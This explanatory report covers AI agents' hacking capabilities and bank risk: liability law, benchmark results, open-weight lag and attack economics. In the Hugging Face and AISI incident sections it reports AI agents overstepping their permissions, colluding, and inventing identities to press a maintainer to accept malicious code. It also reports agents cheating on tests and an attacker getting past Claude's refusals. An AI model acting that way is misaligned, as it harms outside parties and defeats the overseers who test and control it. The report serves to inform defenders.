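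If a thief's agent makes a payment with a stolen password, US law treats the payment as unauthorised. Under a federal rule called Regulation E, the bank bears most of the loss if the customer reports it promptly. The bank must also prove that a disputed payment was authorised, which gives it a strong reason to block agents it can't identify.

The hardest case arises when Meera gives an agent access to her account and it does something she never asked for. Regulation E generally does not protect a customer who gave someone else the means to use her account, unless she has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. Beliūnas (2026) argues in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that sharing a password can therefore transfer the loss to the customer. But lawmakers wrote the rule for people, and it is unclear how it applies to software, or to an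 agent that a criminal has manipulated. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect such questions to test consumer protection law and possibly lead to lawsuits.

Citi, PNC and Citizens now tell customers that customers are liable for what their AI agents do, according to Inteligencia's *AI Agent Liability* (2026). Wells Fargo did the same in November, as PYMNTS reported in *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). These terms may not settle who is liable, because US law does not let banks use contracts to remove consumers' Regulation E protections. By December, regulators were reportedly examining whether banks' policies on liability for agents were unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

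## What can AI agents do in hacking tests, and does it carry over to real systems?

In tests, the best AI agents can take over a small company network that nobody is defending, and they can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in well-protected software. Some of this ability carries over to real systems. Agents being tested have found zero-days in widely used products, and in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a real company. The published tests do not show whether an agent could get through a bank's network while the bank's staff were trying to stop it.

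### Three kinds of test

In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a computer system, and the agent succeeds by retrieving it. Each task tests one skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sorts its tasks into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". These tasks are easy to score, but a real intrusion requires an attacker to use many skills in sequence.

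In an exploit benchmark, the agent gets a known flaw and has to write a working exploit for it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks built from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 193 in the core of the Linux operating system, and 185 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Triggering the flaw may only crash the program, so the agent has to work out how to turn the crash into control of the program. It succeeds if it runs code it should not be able to run and uses that code to read a protected flag. Another AI agent then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

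A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. A second range, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial site where computers control machinery. Ranges are the tests most like a real intrusion, but AISI had only two in spring 2026, so a model's score could depend heavily on how one network was built.

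Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards to measure the most it can do. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's standard filters on, the filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5, usually before the model had used any tools. The scores below are therefore closer to what an attacker could do with an equally capable model that had no working safeguards than to what an ordinary customer could get a model to do.

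### The results from spring 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 soon scored 71.4%.

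Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones". An early version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It never completed "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck on the site's ordinary computers, so this failure isn't evidence that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", an industrial range no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, part of the rise from 3 to 6 completions of "The Last Ones" could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the first completions of "Cooling Tower".

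On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120, with two hours for each flaw. GPT-5.4 managed 54, and no other model managed more than 15. The models did better than these numbers suggest, because many of the flaws probably can't give an attacker control. The benchmark's creators estimated that 60–70% can, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If the true share is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

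The agents achieved these results with standard protections switched off. One of these randomises where a program keeps its data in memory, so an attacker can't predict where to find it. When Wang and colleagues switched the protections on and repeated the tasks each agent had completed, Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. Ordinary protections stopped most of the exploits, but a bank could not rely on them to stop every one.

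The main score also leaves out some successful attacks. Mythos Preview captured the flag 226 times, but 69 of those times it used a different flaw from the assigned one. In a few cases, agents decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for others. Excluding attacks that used other flaws makes comparisons between models fairer, but a real attacker could use any flaw that works.

### Was Mythos overhyped?

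Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, partly because GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and was released without catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026. It treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities.

To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The sceptics' doubts were reasonable for the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave to other organisations was much stronger. Several older benchmarks could not show the difference because both models scored near the maximum.

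The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for using its models to secure software, so the organisations may simply have searched much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier AI tools.

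The curl result is weak evidence about other software, because experts and AI tools have searched curl many times and it may have few flaws left. A bank's own software has probably had much less scrutiny. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, but that its clearest advantages were in writing exploits, judging which flaws were serious and raising fewer false alarms. Those advantages would also help attackers, who could attack sooner with fewer false alarms to check.

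### Models released since the spring

By the summer, Mythos Preview was no longer far ahead. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic did not train specifically for hacking, completed "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts, according to AISI findings quoted in onyxdigital's blog post *It was in the system card*. But Anthropic found that Opus 5 was substantially worse at exploiting flaws than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. A model can therefore do very well on a range while being weaker at writing exploits, perhaps because a range also rewards planning and persistence. Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's own hacking tests.

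ExploitGym scores also rose, but the newer scores are hard to compare with those from the spring. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for verified defenders, and 25.95% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. A month earlier, Wang and colleagues had measured the ordinary model at about 13%. Much of the difference between the ordinary model's two scores probably comes from testing conditions, such as how long it was allowed to work.

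The most detailed results are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general goal. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 42.4% on a revised ExploitGym with 869 tasks, compared with 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 30.3% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

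Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 older V8 flaws, but OpenAI suspects that its training data contained some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled and used another published flaw. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on this version, as noze reports, and used two zero-days. The lower score is better evidence of skill because the model could not have memorised the solutions.

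OpenAI also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system in a laboratory. Experts supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra had the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. It broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to get the exploit working on the official release. Within 12 hours, it found a way to turn limited access to the operating system into full control.

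The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, tested Astra on real software and hardware without planting any flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra completed 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of them, Astra found a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's developers, in a widely used database system. An attacker who could reach a vulnerable server over the network could run commands on it and read its data. Banks keep their ledgers and customer records in databases, so a flaw like this could be serious for them.

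But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's results. The two organisations may have used different definitions or given the model different amounts of time. For example, Astra's browser exploit in Irregular's tests worked only because the testers had switched off the barrier that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Astra can probably break into some very well-protected products when it has their source code and plenty of time, but not reliably.

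Astra also improved at longer operations. Its average success rate in Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. For the same test, Epoch AI lists 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 29.2% for Mythos Preview, the model that had caused alarm five months earlier.

All of these scores need some caution because AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in every one of its hacking tests. An agent that reaches the flag by a shortcut hasn't shown the skill the tester meant to measure. Wang and colleagues had AI judges review the successful attempts for shortcuts, and OpenAI used a similar check, but many tests record only whether the agent got the flag.

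### How fast the abilities are growing

AISI tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. For each model, it calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date to estimate how long this task length takes to double.

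In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task AI agents could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate for the period since late 2024 to 4.7 months. Over a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and to more than an hour and a half at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, although AISI could not tell whether the faster progress would last.

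The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. METR's results for general software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. But the evidence from the longest tasks is weak, because only six would take an expert eight hours or more and AISI had timed few people on them.

This way of measuring progress can also no longer show how capable Mythos Preview is, because the model completed all six of the longest tasks every time. It did this with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), while AISI allowed 100 million for each attempt at a range. Criminals can choose their own limit, and the best models kept improving on the ranges up to the limit AISI set.

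### How far behind open-weight models are

A developer can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore roughly how long banks have to prepare before criminals can run similarly capable models on their own machines.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results on the same tests, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the "The Last Ones" range, it only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro also did relatively worse on the range, so both models were further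 behind in long attacks than in short tasks.

The method measures how long open-weight models took to match older closed models. It can't predict when they will match the newest ones, and AISI warned that its estimate might not hold after the large jump in the spring. AISI's testers also did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so a determined criminal might get better results.

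Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, showed how much the lag depends on the skill being tested. AISI and its US government counterpart, CAISI (2026), tested the model together before the planned release of its files. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in 10 attempts, about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it. But it could not take full control in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 was therefore not yet a Mythos-class model, meaning one with hacking ability comparable to or greater than that of Mythos Preview.

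| Model | Type | Results published | Full completions of "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Closed | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | July 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |
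| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | July 2026 | 8 of 10 |

In August, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the files for its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described Chinese open-weight models as catching up with American frontier models. Two weeks gives banks very little time to patch their systems, and AISI notes that people who have a model's files can often remove its safeguards easily.

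### How a test network differs from a bank

"The Last Ones" has no security staff or defensive software, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. In a bank, one alert could lead someone to cut off the intruder's access. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it initial access.

The limited evidence on how well agents avoid detection is less alarming than the rest. In Irregular's tests of single skills, Astra was much better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws but about the same at evasion, succeeding in 52% of attempts compared with Sol's 51%. The whole set had only 22 tasks, so this is a rough measure, but it suggests that agents' success on undefended ranges could be growing faster than their ability to rob a bank undetected.

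An agent looking for the payment system in a large bank may also have to search thousands of machines rather than 20, and keep track of what it has learned. The designers of the range made sure that a complete route to the goal existed. A real network may not have one, as the failed attack on n8n servers showed.

AISI's range also ends when the agent controls the network, so an agent could complete all 32 steps and still be unable to send or cash out any money.

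But a criminal doesn't need to succeed every time. An agent that succeeds in 1 of 10 attempts could be profitable against a hundred similar lenders, even if it would be a poor choice for robbing one particular bank. Small firms with unpatched servers and exposed test systems, like some of the victims in India, resemble AISI's range more closely than a large bank does. AISI is building ranges with active defences, which should give better evidence about large banks.

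### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into some of Hugging Face's systems, with no criminal involved. The programmer Simon Willison links the incident to ExploitGym, the benchmark Wang and colleagues published in May. According to noze, METR's investigation found that the agents had an impossible task, looked for another way to complete it, and ended up working together on an unauthorised message board.

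Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but it didn't know which model the agent used until OpenAI came forward. OpenAI publicly acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own. A bank in the same position would have good reason to think criminals were attacking it.

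The incident is strong evidence that hacking ability can carry over from tests to a real company. It is weaker evidence that the ability carries over to banks, because Hugging Face is a technology company and the agents were not trying to move money.

OpenAI's main lesson was that its research systems need protection as strong as that on its public products. It concluded that the safeguards on those products would have identified the activity as unsafe. OpenAI has since restricted network access in its research systems, increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and begun requiring alignment tests before its own staff can use its most capable models.

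It is unclear whether newer models are less likely to behave this way. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their permissions when given a hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But in September AISI found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A model may behave well in one kind of test and badly in another, and OpenAI itself cautions that an absence of failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

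### The UK institute's July test

AISI had its own incident the same month. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a test of seven models on two ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

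In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project, apparently to complete its task. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real harm, although it acknowledged that the agents had come close to succeeding in several cases.

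Unlike in the Hugging Face case, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards, as it usually did in such tests. Some task instructions contained mistakes that made the problem look impossible to solve within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. These conditions made the behaviour more likely but don't fully explain it, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

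AISI now requires a specific reason before it gives an agent internet access. It is also adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and more checks that each task has a permitted solution.

Other testers have had similar problems. *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, from Anthropic, describes four cases in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The attempt on the open-source project is probably the most relevant of these incidents for banks, which use a great deal of open-source software. Malicious code in a popular project could get into a bank's systems through a routine update, without an agent attacking the bank directly.

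## How do AI-run attacks differ from conventional automated hacking?

AI agents can deal with obstacles that nobody planned for, which older automated attacks mostly cannot do. This lets them replace some of the work of the skilled person who used to take over when an automated attack got stuck. Agents are slower than a simple program, which can attack thousands of machines in the time an agent needs to respond to one error message.

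### Worms, scanners and botnets

Hackers have automated parts of their work for decades. A scanner checks large numbers of machines for known weaknesses. A botnet, a group of hijacked computers under one operator's control, can flood a website with traffic or try stolen passwords on it. A worm breaks into a machine, copies itself there and attacks other machines without a person directing it.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 spread faster than any AI agent in the reported cases. At first, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Slammer infected at least 75,000 servers, most of them within ten minutes. It had no instructions to steal or destroy anything, but its traffic jammed networks, and for a time customers could not use most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw Slammer exploited six months before the attack.

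In May 2017, the WannaCry worm spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, encrypted their files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin from each victim. Before doing any damage, the program tried to contact a particular web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. A security researcher registered the address, which nobody owned, and this largely halted that version of the worm because its code had no way around the check.

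Conventional automation still works well. In May 2026, a criminal group used self-spreading malware to compromise more than 300 software components in one day, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). No agent-run operation reported in 2026 is known to have compromised so many targets so quickly.

### A script and an agent meet the same obstacle

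Suppose a thief has a working password for a database at Larkfield Savings and wants the customer records. He runs a script that logs in, requests a table named "customers" and copies it. But Larkfield's developers gave the table a different name, so the database returns an error. The script stops, or records the failure and moves on to the next victim.

An agent would get the same error. Its harness adds the error to the record and calls the model again, and the model outputs a command to list the tables. One is named "kyc_master". The model associates that name with "know your customer" checks and outputs a command to read a few rows, which contain names and account numbers. The agent then copies the table.

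A careful programmer could have written a script that lists the tables and searches for likely names. Even the Morris worm of 1988 could get into a machine in several ways, including by guessing passwords. But the programmer has to think of each alternative in advance, while the agent's model can generate one based on what went wrong.

This flexibility makes the agent slower and less predictable than the script, which finishes in a fraction of a second and does the same thing every time. Each of the agent's steps needs a call to the model, and the agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next.

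### Judgment, scale and skill

A script can select files by name or type, but an AI agent can read them and estimate what they are worth. The WannaCry ransomware demanded the same sum from everyone and collected about $140,000, less than a dollar per infected computer. The criminal behind GTG-2002 used Claude to tailor demands of $75,000 or more to each victim's finances, but it is unclear how much the victims paid.

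An agent can also sort through more material than one person could. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, discusses the attacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies and used AI to turn raw data from hundreds of servers into usable intelligence. That work would normally take a team of analysts.

The agents in Anthropic's September cases had some of a worm's reach and some of a skilled team's ability to adapt, working on several victims at a time and adjusting to each network. Worms attack many victims at once but treat them all alike, and a skilled team can handle only a few.

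The number of intrusions has not yet risen sharply, which suggests that not many attackers are doing this. SiliconANGLE reports that CrowdStrike counted about 4% more intrusions in the year to June 2026 than in the year before, and 11% more against financial services. CrowdStrike attributed the small overall rise to attackers putting their time into fewer, more complex campaigns. But it also began counting automated attacks that it had previously left out, so the number of intrusions run by hand may have fallen.

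The evidence that attackers need less skill comes mainly from Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a study of 832 banned accounts. The least skilled users attempted about 16 attack techniques on average, nearly as many as the most skilled, who attempted about 20. But the study has no comparable figure for novices without AI, and a person can use Claude for 16 techniques without getting any of them to work.

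Unskilled criminals could also buy help long before AI agents. Aldasoro and colleagues describe a black market in zero-days, stolen credentials and ready-made hacking tools. A purchased tool works best in situations its maker expected. An agent can also help when something goes wrong, which makes it a better substitute for an expert.

### When an attack pays

Running an agent usually costs less than paying a skilled hacker but more than running a script, which costs almost nothing for each extra victim. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. At mid-2026 cloud prices, those tokens would cost $5,000–10,000 on Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much on several other frontier models, and as little as $50–100 on cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek.

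An attack is profitable on average if its chance of success multiplied by the gain is greater than its cost. The break-even success rate is therefore the cost divided by the gain.

Ransom payments give a rough idea of what attackers gain. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* puts the median ransom paid at $139,875 and finds that 69% of ransomware victims did not pay. If the other 31% each paid the median, criminals would collect an average of about $43,000 per victim. The true average could be quite different, because a few very large ransoms would raise it without changing the median.

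| Model | Cost of one full attempt | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000–10,000 | 12–23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 or GPT-5.5 | About $1,000–2,000 | 2.3–4.6% |
| Cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek | As little as $50–100 | 0.12–0.23% |

An attacker using a cheap model can still make money if hundreds of attempts fail for each success. But a cheap model may succeed much less often, and the leading open-weight models did relatively worse in long simulated attacks than in short tasks.

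Suppose a gang has $75,000 to spend on tokens. The success rates below are invented for illustration. With Mythos Preview, at $7,500 an attempt, the gang could make 10 attempts. If 30% succeeded, it would hit three victims and take in about $130,000. With a cheap model, at $75 an attempt, it could make 1,000 attempts. If 0.5% succeeded, it would hit five victims and take in about $217,000, more than with Mythos Preview. If 0.1% succeeded, it would hit one victim and take in about $43,000, less than it spent. Nobody has published success rates for real attacks that would show which case is closer to the truth.

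The estimate of 100 million tokens is also uncertain. It matches the limit that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set for each attempt at its simulated company network, which had no defenders. An attack on a well-defended bank might need far more tokens, while an attempt that fails early would need fewer. The Cairn campaign gives some support to the low end, since it spent $5,000 attacking the websites of more than 100 companies, or less than $50 per company. However, breaking into a website is only part of an attack.

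Other costs may matter more than tokens. If checking each of the cheap model's attempts takes $500 of a person's time, the break-even success rate rises from about 0.17% to 1.3%. The same $500 makes little difference to an attempt that already costs $7,500. Cheap models are therefore much more attractive to criminals who can leave them unsupervised.

Some attackers don't pay for tokens. SiliconANGLE reports that in May 2026 an attacker took over a cloud account, gave it access to AI models and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. The account's owner would normally receive the bill.

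For a theft the size of Spandana's, roughly $800,000, even a $10,000 attempt would need only a little over a 1% chance of success to cover its cost. But the thieves would also have to pay the mule account suppliers, and lower token prices do little to reduce that cost or the risk of arrest.

### Weaknesses of agents

AI agents can report successes that never happened, as the operators of GTG-1002 found. This problem does not arise with a worm, which spreads only if its code runs on the next machine.

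Public exploit code is also becoming less reliable. Peterson (2026), who reviews published exploits at the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that his team now commonly finds fake AI-written exploits for widely discussed flaws. Many of the code collections the team rejects contain no exploit at all. An agent that downloads exploits from the internet, as knaithe's did, could waste time and tokens on such material.

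Agents can also be noisy, because an agent that tries one approach after another leaves behind failed logins and error messages. A patient human intruder may make far fewer attempts. In a summary of its Threat Hunting Report, CrowdStrike (2026) says that activity by AI agents now gives its threat hunters 2.5 times as many leads to investigate as manual activity. Many of those agents belong to legitimate users, so the extra leads can also make attackers harder to find.

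A company can cut off an agent that runs on its servers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Anthropic banned the accounts in every case in its September report. The model may also refuse requests. Crisanto and colleagues write that Claude repeatedly questioned the Mexican attacker's requests and declined to produce some tools, although the attacker found ways around this.

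An attacker can lose access to a supplier's model for reasons unrelated to the attack. In June 2026, a US export control order led Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its Fable 5 model for almost three weeks. A supplier can't withdraw a script or an open-weight model in this way once it is on the attacker's own machine. However, an attacker who uses an open-weight model has to provide the computers to run it and may have to accept a weaker model.

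### What the 832 banned accounts show

Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 malicious actions by the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The accounts used Claude for 482 techniques, covering all 14 of the tactics then in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. About 84% of the accounts used Claude to avoid detection, but only 0.7% of the recorded actions involved lateral movement, which is moving from one compromised system to another. Most users were therefore preparing attacks or hiding their tools.

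Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of Claude to discover accounts inside networks rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Anthropic interprets these changes as a sign that AI is making attackers more dangerous.

The risk ratings are limited as evidence because they combine the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm, and do not measure how many attacks succeeded. Anthropic also gives lateral movement one of the highest weights in its scoring, which is probably part of the reason it found lateral movement to be the best marker of a high-risk attacker.

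Most of the increase was from low to medium risk. Munera (2026), in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that less than 1% of the 793 accounts in an earlier version of the data were rated high or critical. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

About 80% of the attackers' accounts used Claude Code, which is an agent, but their attacks were not necessarily AI-orchestrated, because a person can use Claude Code to write a single script. Anthropic had no data on attackers who didn't use AI, so the study cannot show how much difference Claude made.

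### Entry routes and familiar techniques

Verizon examined more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Attackers got in through software vulnerabilities in 31% of them, up from 20% a year earlier, making vulnerabilities the most common route for the first time. The share that began with stolen or guessed credentials fell from 22% to 13%. Among financial and insurance firms, 22% of breaches began with a vulnerability, 20% with phishing and 15% with credentials, a more even split than in the full sample.

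Verizon blames slow patching, rather than AI, for the rise in exploited vulnerabilities. The breaches in its report took place between November 2024 and October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out. The press release for the report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), still encourages readers to credit AI by saying that it has shortened the time to exploit known flaws "from months to hours".

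TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that credential abuse also fell partly because Verizon began to count pretexting, in which an attacker talks a victim into letting them in, as a separate method of gaining access.

Verizon's finding that attackers rarely use AI for unusual techniques comes from Anthropic's data on banned accounts, so the two companies' studies are not independent. Researchers found that the median AI-assisted malware technique already appeared in 55 known malicious programs.

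This is good evidence that attackers were mostly using AI for familiar techniques. It cannot show whether they were combining those techniques in new ways, because the count treats each one separately. Verizon also cautioned that rapid progress in AI might make the finding obsolete by the time the report came out.

### Breakout times

Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access and first move to another machine. The average for criminal intrusions fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to CrowdStrike's announcement of its Global Threat Report (2026). A security team that takes an hour to respond to an alert would typically be too late to confine such an intruder to one machine.

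The average fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 48 in 2024, according to Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), so it had already halved before developers and security firms began reporting AI-orchestrated attacks. AI agents may have contributed to the latest fall, but better scripts and a plentiful supply of stolen passwords could have too.

CrowdStrike does not give separate averages for attacks with and without AI, so its data cannot show how much difference agents made. The average also excludes intruders who never got beyond the first machine. Ordinary scripts could have carried out a few very fast attacks.

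CrowdStrike also reports an 89% rise in activity by attackers who use AI. Crisanto and colleagues describe this as a rise in AI-enabled attacks, the wording CrowdStrike uses in its own headline. But if the company counts all activity by groups known to use AI, the figure could include attacks in which AI played little part.

Exploitation also follows soon after exploit code is published. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed for flaws with public exploit code occurred within 48 hours of the code's release. The company writes that this pattern began before frontier models, though it expects them to shorten the time further. Some of the early activity may be harmless. In the first day after one Linux flaw was disclosed, about 94% of the events related to testing with the public code.

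### Vulnerability counts and exploitation rates

Researchers are finding far more vulnerabilities than before. By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries that year in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVEs) (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). Another count put the 2025 total at 48,150. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searches, although some of it comes from organisations adding old records (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026).

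*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) shows that the share of these flaws that attackers exploit fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to about 1.4% in 2026, and has stayed near that level during the year. In the first half of 2026, newly exploited flaws increased by 10% from the previous six months, while new CVEs increased by 45%. If AI were making most new flaws useful to attackers, the two numbers would have risen at similar rates.

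Even if the share of published flaws that attackers exploit stays steady, the number exploited can rise as more are published. At 1.4%, the 100,000 CVEs published by mid-November would correspond to about 1,400 exploited flaws, while VulnCheck added 884 to its list of exploited flaws in all of 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026). The comparison is rough because attackers often begin exploiting a flaw months or years after it is published.

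Garrity's figures on speed are also mixed. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026, but the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed almost the same as in earlier periods, at about 200. Flaws that researchers find with AI do not seem especially likely to be used in attacks. Of 1,061 such flaws, 14 (1.3%) were known to have been exploited.

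*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group, concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace at which flaws are discovered and exploited. Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, an article in The Record, that the group counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The group suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and quickly write exploits for the flaws those patches fix.

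Google and VulnCheck use different lists, and both found more exploited flaws in 2026. Neither count shows how many victims each flaw had, so a flaw that attackers used against one company counts the same as one they used against thousands. The counts also exclude many of the weaknesses reported in the Indian thefts, such as stolen credentials and exposed test systems, which don't have entries in the catalogue.

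### A change of kind, or familiar attacks made cheaper?

Most of the aggregate data support the view that AI makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper. Verizon's researchers, quoted by Munera, wrote that AI's main effect so far was "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) found that configuration mistakes or gaps in security coverage materially helped intruders in more than 90% of incidents. An attacker using an AI agent would often need the same weaknesses.

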